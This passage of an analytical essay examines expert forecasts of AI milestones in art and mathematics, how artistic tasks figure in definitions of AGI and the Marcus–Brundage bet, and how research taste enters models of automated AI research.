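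The date for the bestseller from the 2016 answers comes from Zhang and colleagues' reanalysis, so it may differ from the date the original researchers published. For HLMI, the same answers give 2058 by Zhang and colleagues' method and 2061 by Grace and colleagues'.

The first row of the table has machines doing every task better than people a year before they can write a bestseller. Taken literally, this is contradictory, but one year is too small a difference to take seriously in surveys like these. The closeness of the dates suggests that the experts of 2016, as a group, thought writing a bestseller was about as hard as everything else put together, which is nearly the same as thinking it is AI-complete.

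By 2019 the experts no longer thought that writing a bestseller required general intelligence. Their date for the bestseller had moved almost 25 years earlier, even though GovAI had asked a stricter question about it. Their date for general AI had hardly changed, even though GovAI had used an easier definition, which required only that machines outperform the typical paid worker at more than 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that advances in language models may explain the earlier bestseller date. If the experts had still thought that a bestseller required general intelligence, those advances should have brought both dates forward.

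A comparison of individual forecasters supports the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation between when people expected general AI and when they expected the milestones. This is only weak evidence that people saw the two as unrelated, because each milestone had an average of about 36 forecasts. With so few, a correlation for any single milestone would have to exceed about 0.33 to be significant.

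Between 2022 and 2023 the dates did move together. Among people who named years, the expected wait for the bestseller fell by about 6 years (95 per cent interval 2.4 to 9.7), the largest fall for any task. The wait for HLMI fell by more than 12 years. The waits for the two song tasks fell by between 2 and 3 years, which could be chance. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. It could write prose and answer questions on almost any subject, so it gave people a reason to revise their forecasts for both the bestseller and HLMI, even if they thought the two abilities were separate.

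The forecast date for HLMI depends heavily on how the question describes it. The 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 50 per cent chance by 2047, but gave full automation of labor a 50 per cent chance only by 2116. This gap is hard to defend, since an occupation seems to consist of tasks, and machines that could do every task could do every job. Grace and colleagues do not know the reason for it. The people asked about occupations may have been more cautious because they had just made forecasts for four real jobs, including surgeon. Adamczewski combines the two questions, takes medians instead of means, and gets 2073. He also finds that 2047 has received far more publicity than 2116.

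### Art and mathematics

The 2023 respondents expected mathematics to take much longer than art. They gave machines a 50 per cent chance of routinely proving theorems fit for top journals, and choosing which theorems to prove, by 2045. They gave machines the same chance of solving a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, by 2050. Of the 39 tasks, they expected this one to take the longest.

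The mathematical tasks require work at the top of the profession, one of them routinely, while the artistic tasks require a single commercial success, which need not be great music or literature. So the forecasts don't quite mean that the experts thought art was easier. A fairer comparison is with the Putnam competition, an exam for undergraduates whose problems have known solutions. The experts expected machines to match the best human entrants within ten years, but still later than they expected a machine to write a bestseller. They therefore seem to have thought difficult reasoning would take machines longer than popular writing, even when the mathematics was not original.

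The respondents who forecast full automation also named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Grace and colleagues sorted the answers into standard groups of occupations. "Computer and Mathematical" received 91 answers, the sciences 77, healthcare 56, management 49, and "Arts, Design, Entertainment, Sports, and Media" 39. The arts group includes athletes, so some of the 39 answers may not have been about art.

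The 91 answers may reflect the respondents' occupation more than expert knowledge of how hard computing and mathematics are. The respondents work in computing, and they see the difficulties of their own job much more clearly than those of a novelist's. The survey had also just asked them when machines would replace AI researchers, which may have suggested the answer. Novelists might well have put writing first.

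The order the experts expected now looks wrong. If OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, holds up and the model needed no human help, machines reached the last task on the list about 24 years earlier than forecast. The experts had little reason in 2023 to foresee how well reinforcement learning with checkable answers would work for mathematics.

### The artistic milestones so far

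Experts can misjudge a milestone even when it is only months away. In 2019, GovAI's respondents gave a 50 per cent chance that an AI system would outperform professional testers on every game in a set of Atari games by 2024. The 2016 respondents had said 2033. Within six months of the 2019 survey, DeepMind announced a system that beat the human benchmark. Zhang and colleagues also found that the 2016 forecasts implied about four milestones would be reached by January 2022. Two had been reached by then, a difference that could be due to chance.

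The Top 40 song is probably feasible already. Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" peaked at No. 58 on the main American chart, and a ballad whose melody and vocals came from Suno reached No. 1 in South Korea. The difference between No. 58 and No. 40 depends on how many people hear a song as well as on how good it is, and a rich laboratory with a year could generate and test far more songs than Flexin did. The main doubt is how much of the work AI did. People wrote the Korean ballad's words and revised its chords, and Flexin denies that AI made his recording, so neither is clearly a case of a system outputting "the complete song". Under GovAI's stricter question, the milestone had not been met by the end of November 2026.

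Nobody has properly tested whether a machine can imitate a particular artist. The listening tests of 2025 compared AI music with human music in general. To judge this milestone, researchers would need listeners who know the artist well and songs the artist recorded but never released, since those listeners would recognize released songs. In a similar test, nearly all the theory and composition teachers at Eastman mistook EMI's mazurka for Chopin, but that was only one piece, and a pianist played it. A fake Taylor Swift song would also have to imitate her voice and lyrics. Copyright lawsuits might stop a company from trying, but they don't affect whether it is technically possible.

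The bestseller is the most uncertain of the three. Trained writers slightly preferred the fine-tuned ChatGPT's passages to those of skilled people, but a typical novel is about two hundred times as long as those passages. However, a short story would also count under the wording, and a laboratory that spent a year training a model to write popular fiction might do much better than general-purpose models do now.

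Sales figures would not settle the matter quickly, because most human novels fail too. Suppose that one in 200 novels by unknown authors reaches the list. Publishers would have to release about 600 machine novels of the same quality to have a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. We would therefore learn almost nothing from a few failures, and not much more from one success under a celebrity's name.

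### How much a hit song should change a forecast

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that general AI is near, meaning that HLMI will arrive within ten years, say. Then an AI-generated song reaches the Top 40. Bayes' rule gives her new probability:

$$P(\text{near} \mid \text{hit}) = \frac{P(\text{hit} \mid \text{near}) \times 0.1}{P(\text{hit} \mid \text{near}) \times 0.1 + P(\text{hit} \mid \text{not near}) \times 0.9}$$

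Suppose a forecaster starts with a probability of 0.1 that general AI is near, and thinks a hit has a probability of 0.9 if it is. If she thinks engineers could probably make a hit anyway, she might put the probability of a hit at 0.8 when general AI is not near. A hit would then raise her probability that general AI is near from 10 per cent to only 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.72), or 11 per cent. If she thinks a hit would be very unlikely without general AI, she might use 0.05 instead of 0.8, and a hit would raise her probability to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.045), or 67 per cent.

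Two people can therefore hear the same song, start from the same prior and reach very different conclusions without either making a logical error, because they disagree about how likely the hit was if general AI is still far away. The way music generators work supports a figure much closer to 0.8 than to 0.05, since a program such as MusicGen can only produce music.

A forecaster may not know at first how a hit song was made. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that an easy method exists and that none does. If general AI is not near, she puts the probability of a hit at 0.8 with an easy method and 0.05 without one, which averages 0.425. The hit then raises her probability that general AI is near from 10 to 19 per cent. If she later learns that a program with no other abilities made the song, her probability should fall to 11 per cent. News reports usually cover the hit but not the method,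 so their readers are likely to keep the higher estimate.

The experts' own forecasts put a limit on how much the imitation of a particular artist could mean. A machine that can do every task can do this one too, and when one event guarantees another, Bayes' rule becomes simple:

$$P(\text{HLMI} \mid \text{song}) = \frac{P(\text{HLMI})}{P(\text{song})}$$

Adamczewski's reading of the 2023 curve gives a 20 per cent chance of HLMI by 2031. The experts gave the imitation song at least a 50 per cent chance of being feasible by 2028, and therefore by 2031. Someone who accepted both figures and learned only that the song was feasible by 2031 should raise the chance of HLMI by then to at most 0.2 / 0.5, or 40 per cent. This limit is rough because the two figures are averages over partly different people, but it is low enough that the song should not be treated as near-proof of general AI.

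The same calculation gives a very different answer for theorem proving. The experts gave HLMI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2047 and publishable theorems only a slightly higher chance, so the ratio is close to 1. On these figures, machines that routinely proved such theorems in 2047 would almost certainly be able to do everything else. The models of 2026 give reason to doubt this, since their mathematics seems to have improved more than their fiction. A forecaster who learns this should raise her estimate of how likely machines were to do such mathematics without general AI, just as she should for a song when she learns how a music generator works.

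Sceptics can also use Bayes' rule when an expected hit fails to appear. If the probability of a hit is 0.9 when general AI is near and 0.8 when it is not, the chance of no hit is 10 per cent in the first case and 20 per cent in the second. The absence of a hit would therefore lower the forecaster's estimate that general AI is near from 10 per cent to about 5, a bigger change than a hit would have caused. But if the charts don't admit AI-generated songs, her estimate should stay at 10 per cent.

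## Artistic tasks in definitions of general AI and in a public bet

Definitions of general AI differ on whether a machine must be able to write good songs or novels, so anyone who forecasts it has to decide whether to require this. When OpenAI claimed in September 2026 that an "AGI era" had begun, a researcher quoted in ACS's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts disagree* said no definition was stable enough to judge the claim.

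Adding artistic tasks to a definition of general AI can delay the forecast date or leave it unchanged, depending on how distinct the forecaster thinks intelligence and aesthetic ability are. Suppose she gives machines a 50 per cent chance of doing all the non-artistic tasks by 2030 and a 75 per cent chance by 2034. If she thinks any machine that could do those tasks could also write a good novel, adding the novel changes nothing. If she thinks such a machine would have only a two-in-three chance of being able to write one, her 50 per cent date moves to 2034, because 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.5.

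### Music's share of an AGI score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AI to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The paper starts from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of mental tests. The theory places *g* at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and many narrow abilities at the bottom. The paper tests ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points, and a score of 100 means AGI.

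| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

In August 2026 the official page of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for these two models.

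Music falls under auditory processing, where a system can earn up to 4 points for recognizing speech, 3 for having a natural voice, and 1 each for rhythm and musical judgment. In the rhythm tests, the system has to repeat a rhythm, keep a beat going, or say whether two rhythms are the same. In the judgment tests, it has to say which of two notes is higher, which of two chords clashes more, or what is odd about a film fanfare. Like the tests that the Swedish twins took, these measure listening rather than composing.

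GPT-5 scored 0 on both musical items. A system that failed only these would score 98, so strictly it would not be AGI. A well-educated person with amusia might not reach 100 either. But forecasters can choose a lower threshold. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) ask when a company will release a model that scores above 95, which a model with no musical ability could do. Adam Khoja, who also worked on the definition, gives this a 50 per cent chance by the end of 2028 and 80 per cent by the end of 2030. Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to fix the weaknesses in hearing anyway, since they suspect that large AI companies have given audio a low priority.

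Generating pictures and short videos is worth another 3 points, so a system that failed at both music and visual generation would score exactly 95. That score would miss Khoja's original threshold. But in a later note on his article with Hiscott, Khoja repeated his forecast with a threshold of 95 or more, which the system would meet.

None of these points depends on beauty. The picture tests include a horse with eight legs, and Abraham Lincoln touching his toes while George Washington does chin-ups. A system earns full marks for writing if it scores 4 out of 6 on the essays in an American graduate-school entrance exam. It could therefore score 100 without composing a tune, writing a poem, dancing or playing the violin. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out that Hendrycks and colleagues left out the six physical or sensory abilities in a standard list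 of sixteen.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable. If they had weighted Gardner's seven intelligences equally, a system that failed completely at music would lose 14 points instead of 2.

The method of adding up the scores can matter even more than the weights. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an ordinary average lets brilliance at mathematics make up for having no long-term memory. He proposes a family of averages:

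$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here *n* is the number of abilities and each *s* is a score out of 100. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* falls, the lowest scores pull the result down more. At *p* = 0, the formula gives the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the scores. Fourati averages the results for values of *p* from −1 to 1. This gives GPT-5 a score of 24, compared with an ordinary average of 58 for the scores he used.

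Fourati's change makes little difference to the score of a system that is perfect at everything except music. The system scores 80 on auditory ability and 100 on the other nine, which gives an ordinary average of 98 and a geometric mean of 97.8. But if music were an eleventh ability and the system scored 0 on it, the ordinary average would be 91 and the geometric mean would be 0. (Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny number to keep the formula workable, which would raise the geometric mean to about 19.) Under the geometric mean, the same musical failure can therefore lower a system's score by about 2 points or by more than 80, depending on whether the designers treat music as a separate ability.

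### Most work or every occupation

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, define AGI mainly by whether systems can do "most economically valuable work at or above human level". They note that OpenAI's charter has a similar definition. Because the definition requires only "most" such work, a machine could fail at writing songs and novels and still qualify, provided that everything it could not do made up less than half of the value of all work.

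The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of experts, sets a much higher standard in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It defines AGI as a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Those occupations include writing novels and composing music, so a system that fell short in these would not qualify, even if it met the standard in all the others. HLMI, the surveys' version of general AI, also covers every task.

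The forecasting site Metaculus uses a list of tests for its questions about weak and strong AGI. Sarma and colleagues mention that some of these include robotics. The harder question also requires a machine to pass for a person in a long conversation with judges who are trying to expose it. None of the tests is artistic in itself. A judge could ask for a poem, but the machine could decline without giving itself away, because many people would decline too. In the sample conversation in Turing's 1950 paper, the respondent refuses to write a sonnet.

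| Definition | Standard | Could a machine with no artistic ability qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult, on ten abilities | Not with 100 points, but perhaps with 95 |
| OpenAI's charter; Sarma and colleagues | Most economically valuable work | Yes |
| Metaculus's harder question | Stated tests, including robotics | Probably |
| Forecasting Research Institute | The 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | No |

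The forecast date is later for the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, which clearly requires art. The Institute's median expert says 2050, assuming that AGI arrives this century. Khoja gives a 50 per cent chance of AGI by the end of 2028, and Sarma and colleagues put Metaculus's estimates at around 2030. But different people made these forecasts, and the Institute's definition is also more demanding about law, medicine and everything else, so art may explain very little of the gap. Sarma and colleagues add that people with similar training and the same data often disagree even when they use the same definition.

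Comparing forecasts by the same people is more informative. In *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, Ren and Khoja (2025) give an 85 per cent chance that AI will write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases by the end of 2027. They give a 70 per cent chance that by early 2028 it will write a full film script roughly comparable to that of a big-budget studio film. A definition that required both would have at most a 70 per cent chance of being met by then, or about 60 per cent if the two were independent. They also give a 70 per cent chance that AI will make a complete film of that standard, but by the end of 2029, nearly two years later than the script.

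### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

The psychologist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of generative AI, is one of the authors of *A Definition of AGI*, which has no test of novel-writing. Ten months before it appeared, he had included much harder artistic tasks in a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. On 30 December 2024, Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, listed ten tasks:

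1. Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarize it without spoilers.
2. Answer questions about the plot, characters and motives of a new novel.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality, without inventing facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
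7. Write "Pulitzer-caliber books, fiction and non-fiction".
8. Write "Oscar-caliber screenplays".
9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries.
10. Translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

If AI can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. Each has pledged to donate his amount whoever wins, so the result only affects who picks the charities. At these odds, Brundage breaks even if his chance of winning is 20,000/22,000, or 91 per cent. Forecasts from 54 people on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* put his chance at 17 per cent in January 2025, but that was before most of the progress of 2025 and 2026.

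Brundage could win without the books and screenplays, but only if AI did all eight of the other tasks. These include Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries, so his chance of winning that way can't be higher than the chance of such a discovery. Even if each of the eight had a 90 per cent chance, independently of the others, the chance of all eight would be 0.9 to the eighth power, or 43 per cent. If the books and the screenplays each had an even chance, his chance of winning would rise to 75 per cent. In practice, one advance in AI might help with many of the tasks at once, which would make the artistic tasks less important to the outcome. However, if engaging obituaries count as literature, only seven of the tasks are non-artistic, one fewer than Brundage needs to win.

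*2025 in AI predictions* records Marcus's forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. AI's progress in mathematics in 2026 has probably improved Brundage's chances on the last task, since OpenAI's models have written many proofs in Lean. It might also help with the ninth, if the judges accept a mathematical result as "Nobel-caliber" even though there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics. This progress is much weaker evidence that AI can write the books and screenplays.

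### Whether general AI should have to make art

The case for including art is that people everywhere sing and tell stories, so a machine that can't do so lacks part of human versatility. Writing a novel also tests whether a system can combine memory, planning and an understanding of other minds over hundreds of pages. Hendrycks and colleagues test these abilities mostly through short, separate tasks. A critic can reply that planning a complicated legal case would test the same combination without any dispute about beauty. That is largely right, but planning a legal case would not test whether the system knows what will move or amuse a reader.

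A different objection to the prize-level tasks is that almost no well-educated adult could do them. One reader of Marcus and Brundage's post argued that books, screenplays and discoveries of this standard would show substantially more than AGI. This is a good argument against requiring a Pulitzer-caliber novel, but it applies equally to the Nobel-caliber discovery and doesn't justify leaving out art altogether. A definition could ask for the kind of story an ordinary parent invents at bedtime. Current language models can probably write one already, so requiring art would delay forecasts mainly if the definition demanded excellence.

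Culture also matters most when people judge excellence. A prize jury may reward a novel for its subject or for what its author has lived through, and juries in another decade might choose differently. If the judges know that a machine wrote a book, they may mark it down, as readers in the labelling experiments did. Marcus and Brundage avoid some of this by requiring a book of prize caliber rather than an actual prize, but somebody still has to judge whether a book is that good.

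Judges often disagree about this. In the blind test of short prose passages, the trained writers' agreement score of 0.41 means that two of them would choose the same passage about 70 per cent of the time. Suppose they share one standard but each applies it imperfectly. If each judge is right with probability *a*, two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$a^2 + (1-a)^2 = 0.70$$

This gives an *a* of about 0.82, and the majority of three such judges would be right about 91 per cent of the time. General readers agreed only 54 per cent of the time, which gives an *a* of about 0.64, and a majority of three would be right 71 per cent of the time. If judges disagree because they have different standards, a larger panel only shows which standard is more popular.

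### Rules that reduce disputes

Marcus and Brundage agreed in advance that a panel acceptable to both would decide the bet, and that it could take months and consult anyone it likes. Each task should require no more than about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. Some tailoring is allowed, but ten completely separate systems would not count. The books, screenplays and discoveries must be produced with "little or no human involvement". These rules exclude a system built at enormous cost for a single novel, and a novel that a skilled editor had to fix. They do not specify how many manuscripts a system may produce, or who may choose the best. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes a related gap in the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which does not state whether performance in response to a prompt is enough.

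The rule proposed for the mathematical task is much more precise. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the task, Marcus and Brundage proposed a test on 20 papers from different areas, using theorems and definitions from existing libraries of formal mathematics. The AI must translate all 20 proofs correctly. They proposed no comparable test for the screenplays. Ren and Khoja's forecasts also define the mathematical task more precisely than the artistic one. Litt is to judge whether an AI has written a number-theory paper good enough for a leading journal, using at most $100,000 of computing. For the film script, they name no judge and ask only that it be "pretty good".

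Naming works for comparison would make artistic standards clearer. In *Hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster asks whether AI, given a one-paragraph prompt, can make a text adventure game that is as good as the existing game *Counterfeit Monkey* and offers at least ten hours of play. Anyone can play both games, so this standard is much clearer than "high quality". But the forecaster is also the judge, and might be too generous or too strict without noticing. The forecaster also suspects that many games advertised as almost entirely AI-made involved more human work than a single prompt.

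Under a better rule for the screenplay, trained readers would compare machine scripts with recent Oscar nominees they had not read or seen, without knowing which were which. The machine would succeed if readers chose its scripts at least half the time. The rule should also state the number of comparisons, because chance alone could move the result of 100 independent comparisons by about 10 percentage points either way. The organizers would have to publish how many scripts the system wrote and who selected them. This would not make the readers' taste correct, but both sides could agree in advance to accept the result.

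Forecasters can also avoid making the arrival of AGI depend on one disputed screenplay. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing a system's scores on each ability as well as the total. A survey could ask the same people when they expect AGI under a definition that includes artistic tasks, and when they expect it under the same definition without them. The gap between the two dates would show how much each person's forecast depends on the artistic tasks.

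## Research taste in forecasts of automated AI research

Forecasters who leave songs and novels out of their definition of general AI may still have to forecast a kind of taste. Several AI companies want AI systems to take over AI research, which could make progress much faster. Such systems would have to write code, run experiments, and choose which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. Skill at making those choices is called *research taste*. If machines acquire it much more slowly than they learn to code, explosive progress will probably come later than forecast.

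### Beauty or prediction

Some mathematicians have thought that good research depends on a sense of beauty. In a 1908 essay on mathematical creation, Henri Poincaré argued that the unconscious mind tries out many combinations of ideas, and only those that appeal to the mathematician's sense of beauty reach consciousness. He believed the beautiful combinations were also the useful ones. If so, beauty guides the search for new results, something the Illiac's counterpoint rules could not do for melodies. G. H. Hardy called beauty "the first test" in *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940), and wrote that "there is no permanent place in the world for ugly mathematics". His claim is more about which mathematics lasts than about how anyone finds it.

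Poincaré admitted that his sense of beauty could mislead him. His sudden inspirations were sometimes false, and he noticed that the false ideas would usually have been elegant if true.

On a rival view, research taste is the ability to predict what will work. The essay *You can't skip exploration* calls it "a learned feel for value of information". An experiment has a high value of information if its result is likely to change what researchers do next. For example, a cheap test of two training methods is valuable if nobody knows which is better and a company is about to spend millions on one of them. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* defines taste more broadly, to cover the intuitions and judgment behind all of a researcher's open-ended decisions.

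The two views are compatible, because a sense of beauty may be how a good prediction feels to an experienced researcher. But they differ about what counts as a mistake. If taste is prediction, an elegant idea that fails was a bad choice, however many experts admired it. A later result can't show in the same way that experts were wrong to admire a song. Developers can train language models on the results of experiments, so the models' poor judgment of stories is only weak evidence that they will have poor research taste.

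An experiment can show that a method works, but not that the problem was worth solving. Pure mathematicians often choose problems because they find them beautiful or deep. An AI company usually has a more measurable goal, such as making training cheaper, and can accept an ugly method that achieves it. So predicting results is probably a larger part of research taste in AI than in mathematics.

### How taste enters the AI Futures Project's model

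The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, gives research taste a central role in its *AI Futures Model* (2025). The *AI Futures Model* defines research taste as how good an AI is at choosing research directions and at selecting and interpreting experiments. It has one milestone for coding and another for taste. An Automated Coder can replace a company's entire coding staff. A Superhuman AI Researcher can also match the taste of the company's best human researcher, so the company no longer needs human researchers.

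Once AI does all the coding, the company can write experiments faster than its chips can run them. If the chips are already busy, coding a hundred times as fast adds nothing. Suppose that the chips can run 100 experiments a month, that 4 per cent of the ideas a typical researcher picks work, and that each one that works makes AI training 1 per cent more efficient. After a year the company has made 48 improvements, and its training is 1.6 times as efficient (1.01 to the 48th power). If a researcher with much better taste picks ideas that work 3.7 times as often, the company makes about 178 improvements with the same chips, and its training becomes 5.9 times as efficient.

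In the model's original estimate, the best researcher's chosen experiments were 3.7 times as valuable as the median researcher's. The model places the best researcher about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, so each standard deviation multiplies the value of the chosen experiments by about 1.5. In the model, an AI's taste rises by a fixed number of standard deviations each time its *effective compute* grows tenfold. Effective compute is the computing developers would need to build an equally capable AI with today's methods, so it grows when they get more chips or better software.

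The same rule extends far beyond the human range. A Superintelligent AI Researcher, a later milestone, is ahead of the best human by twice as much as the best human is ahead of the median, so its taste would be 3.7 cubed, or about 51 times the median. Nobody has worked with such a researcher, so evidence about people can't confirm this extrapolation.

The example also leaves out the fact that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In the model, software efficiency *S* grows at a rate proportional to

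$$\frac{\text{taste} \times \text{experiments run}}{S^{\beta}}$$

where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If the number of chips stays the same, taste grows in proportion to *S* to the power *m*. The median settings in December 2025 were 0.315 for β and 0.248 for *m*. Taste therefore doubles after about four doublings of efficiency. By then a further improvement takes 2.4 times as much research effort, but taste has only doubled. So the next doubling of taste takes 2.4/2, or about 1.2 times as long as the last. In general, the ratio is

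$$b = 2^{\beta/m - 1}$$

If *b* is below 1, each doubling is faster than the one before, and progress accelerates without more chips or better coding. The AI Futures Project calls this a "taste-only singularity". It happens in 38 per cent of the model's simulations but not in the median case.

The table shows what happens if taste improves faster or more slowly, with β fixed at 0.315 and the first doubling of taste assumed to take a year.

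| *m* | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for three doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.124 (half the median) | 2.9 times as long | 12.4 years |
| 0.248 (the median) | 1.2 times as long | 3.7 years |
| 0.315 | Equally long | 3 years |
| 0.5 (about twice the median) | 0.77 times as long | 2.4 years |

Slow improvement in research taste would mainly delay what happens after AI takes over coding, and would have much less effect on when that happens. The delays would be shorter than those in the table because the full model also includes growth in the number of chips and improvements in coding.

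At the median setting, *m* would need to be only about 27 per cent higher for the doublings to stop slowing down. Most of these numbers are informed guesses. The AI Futures Project reports that in August 2026 Eli Lifland, one of the model's makers, raised his estimate of how fast AI taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3 and his ratio of the best researcher to the median from 3.7 to 4. If December's figure used the old values and nothing else changed, the new values would make each doubling take about 7 per cent longer than the last, instead of 20 per cent. But the forecasters also began to allow for the time it takes to train a new AI before it can benefit from better software, which makes very fast progress less likely.

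METR, a research group that measures AI abilities, published a rival forecast, *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), that combines taste with software engineering instead of treating it as a separate skill. METR therefore offers it as a forecast of when automation will arrive, not of how fast progress will be afterwards. If taste lags far behind coding, even METR's date could be too early, because nearly complete automation could not happen until taste caught up.

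### Agents that could run experiments but not do the research

In the best test of AI agents on open-ended research so far, the agents did all the engineering but failed to answer the questions. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect that the data given to a certain kind of model has changed in character. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of AI usage and access to chips for experiments. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper. The agents' papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

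The agents reviewed the literature, fixed broken computing equipment without help and ran hundreds of experiments. Both reviewers said the initial hypotheses resembled their own early approaches. But the agents rejected these hypotheses after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent working on data changes dropped six approaches within fourteen hours, with 110 hours left, and then argued that models' internal workings gave no advantage in detecting such changes. One reviewer called this conclusion "a huge leap". If a small test reveals a good idea only 30 per cent of the time, an agent that drops ideas after one failed test will discard 70 per cent of its good ones.

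This is a failure of research taste as the AI Futures Project defines it, because the definition includes interpreting experiments as well as choosing them. It also suggests that having promising ideas and knowing when to abandon them are partly separate skills.

The agents were better at finding faults than at correcting them. Each could ask another AI to review its draft, and in fifteen rounds the AI reviewers never recommended acceptance. They found many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but mixed them with minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the AI reviewers may not have much taste either, since both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good.

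Not all the failures were about taste. The agents spent less than half of their AI budget and exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have led to rejection regardless of the paper's quality. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software. That agent spent its whole budget in just over two days, but its experiments were still too small to support its conclusions, and it contributed nothing new.

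Two papers are a small sample. Agents with a 30 per cent chance of acceptance per paper would have both rejected about half the time, though the very low scores are stronger evidence than the rejections alone. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They have released the reviews so that others can check their interpretation.

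In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said that it had built an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to the company, people direct the intern and still set the research priorities. If OpenAI's measurements are right, the intern could save researchers a great deal of time, but that would be little evidence that AI can decide what to work on. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

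### Agreeing with experts and predicting results

Two direct tests of research taste gave very different results for the same model, Opus 5. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton asked AI models which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers would prefer. Experts agreed with the preferred answer 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, did so 60 per cent of the time, and the others, including Opus 5, did not do clearly better than guessing. But the AI Futures Project reports preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Opus 5 was on a par with "expert humans" at research taste, on tasks with verifiable answers.

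The findings are consistent if agreeing with experts and predicting results are different abilities. The findings could also differ because the tasks came from different fields or because P-Zero's experts were less skilled. P-Zero's full evaluation had not been published when the AI Futures Project described it, so it deserves less weight than a published test.

Experts' preferences may be a poor guide to good research. To create the test, Baig and colleagues had ten researchers score 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Before discussing the proposals, the researchers agreed on which of two was better only 53 per cent of the time, hardly more than chance and about as often as general readers agreed about short passages of prose. After discussion, agreement rose to 68 per cent where the researcher whose preference served as the answer was strongly confident. Baig and colleagues selected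 the final test's 92 pairs partly because one proposal had scored at least two points higher out of five, so the 77 per cent describes relatively clear cases.

Experts who disagree this much may be predicting badly, or they may value different things. More discussion cannot settle which, because two researchers may talk each other into the same mistake. Running the proposed experiments would show who predicted the results better, but it would not show whose questions mattered more.

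Fable 5's lead over the other models may be partly luck. With 92 pairs, a model that guessed would score 60 per cent or more about 3 per cent of the time. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, so if all of them guessed independently, at least one would do that well about 40 per cent of the time. But Fable 5 improved from 48 to 60 per cent when it did more reasoning, and by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time, which is some evidence of real ability.

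Some of the models' errors look easier to correct than a lack of taste. Each proposal responded to a question that researchers had written or approved, and the models gave too much weight to how well the proposal answered it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy on pairs of proposals that shared a question rose by 17 percentage points, though there were only 18 such pairs.

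Developers could train a model's judgment on expert preferences or on the results of past experiments. A model trained on preferences would learn to choose what experts like and would copy their mistakes. With past experiments, developers could show the model two ideas, ask which worked better, and reward answers that match the record. In principle, this model could become a better judge of ideas than the researchers who ran the experiments. But the record would need to include failures, which researchers often do not publish, and lessons from small experiments might not apply to large ones.

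### What would separate the forecasts

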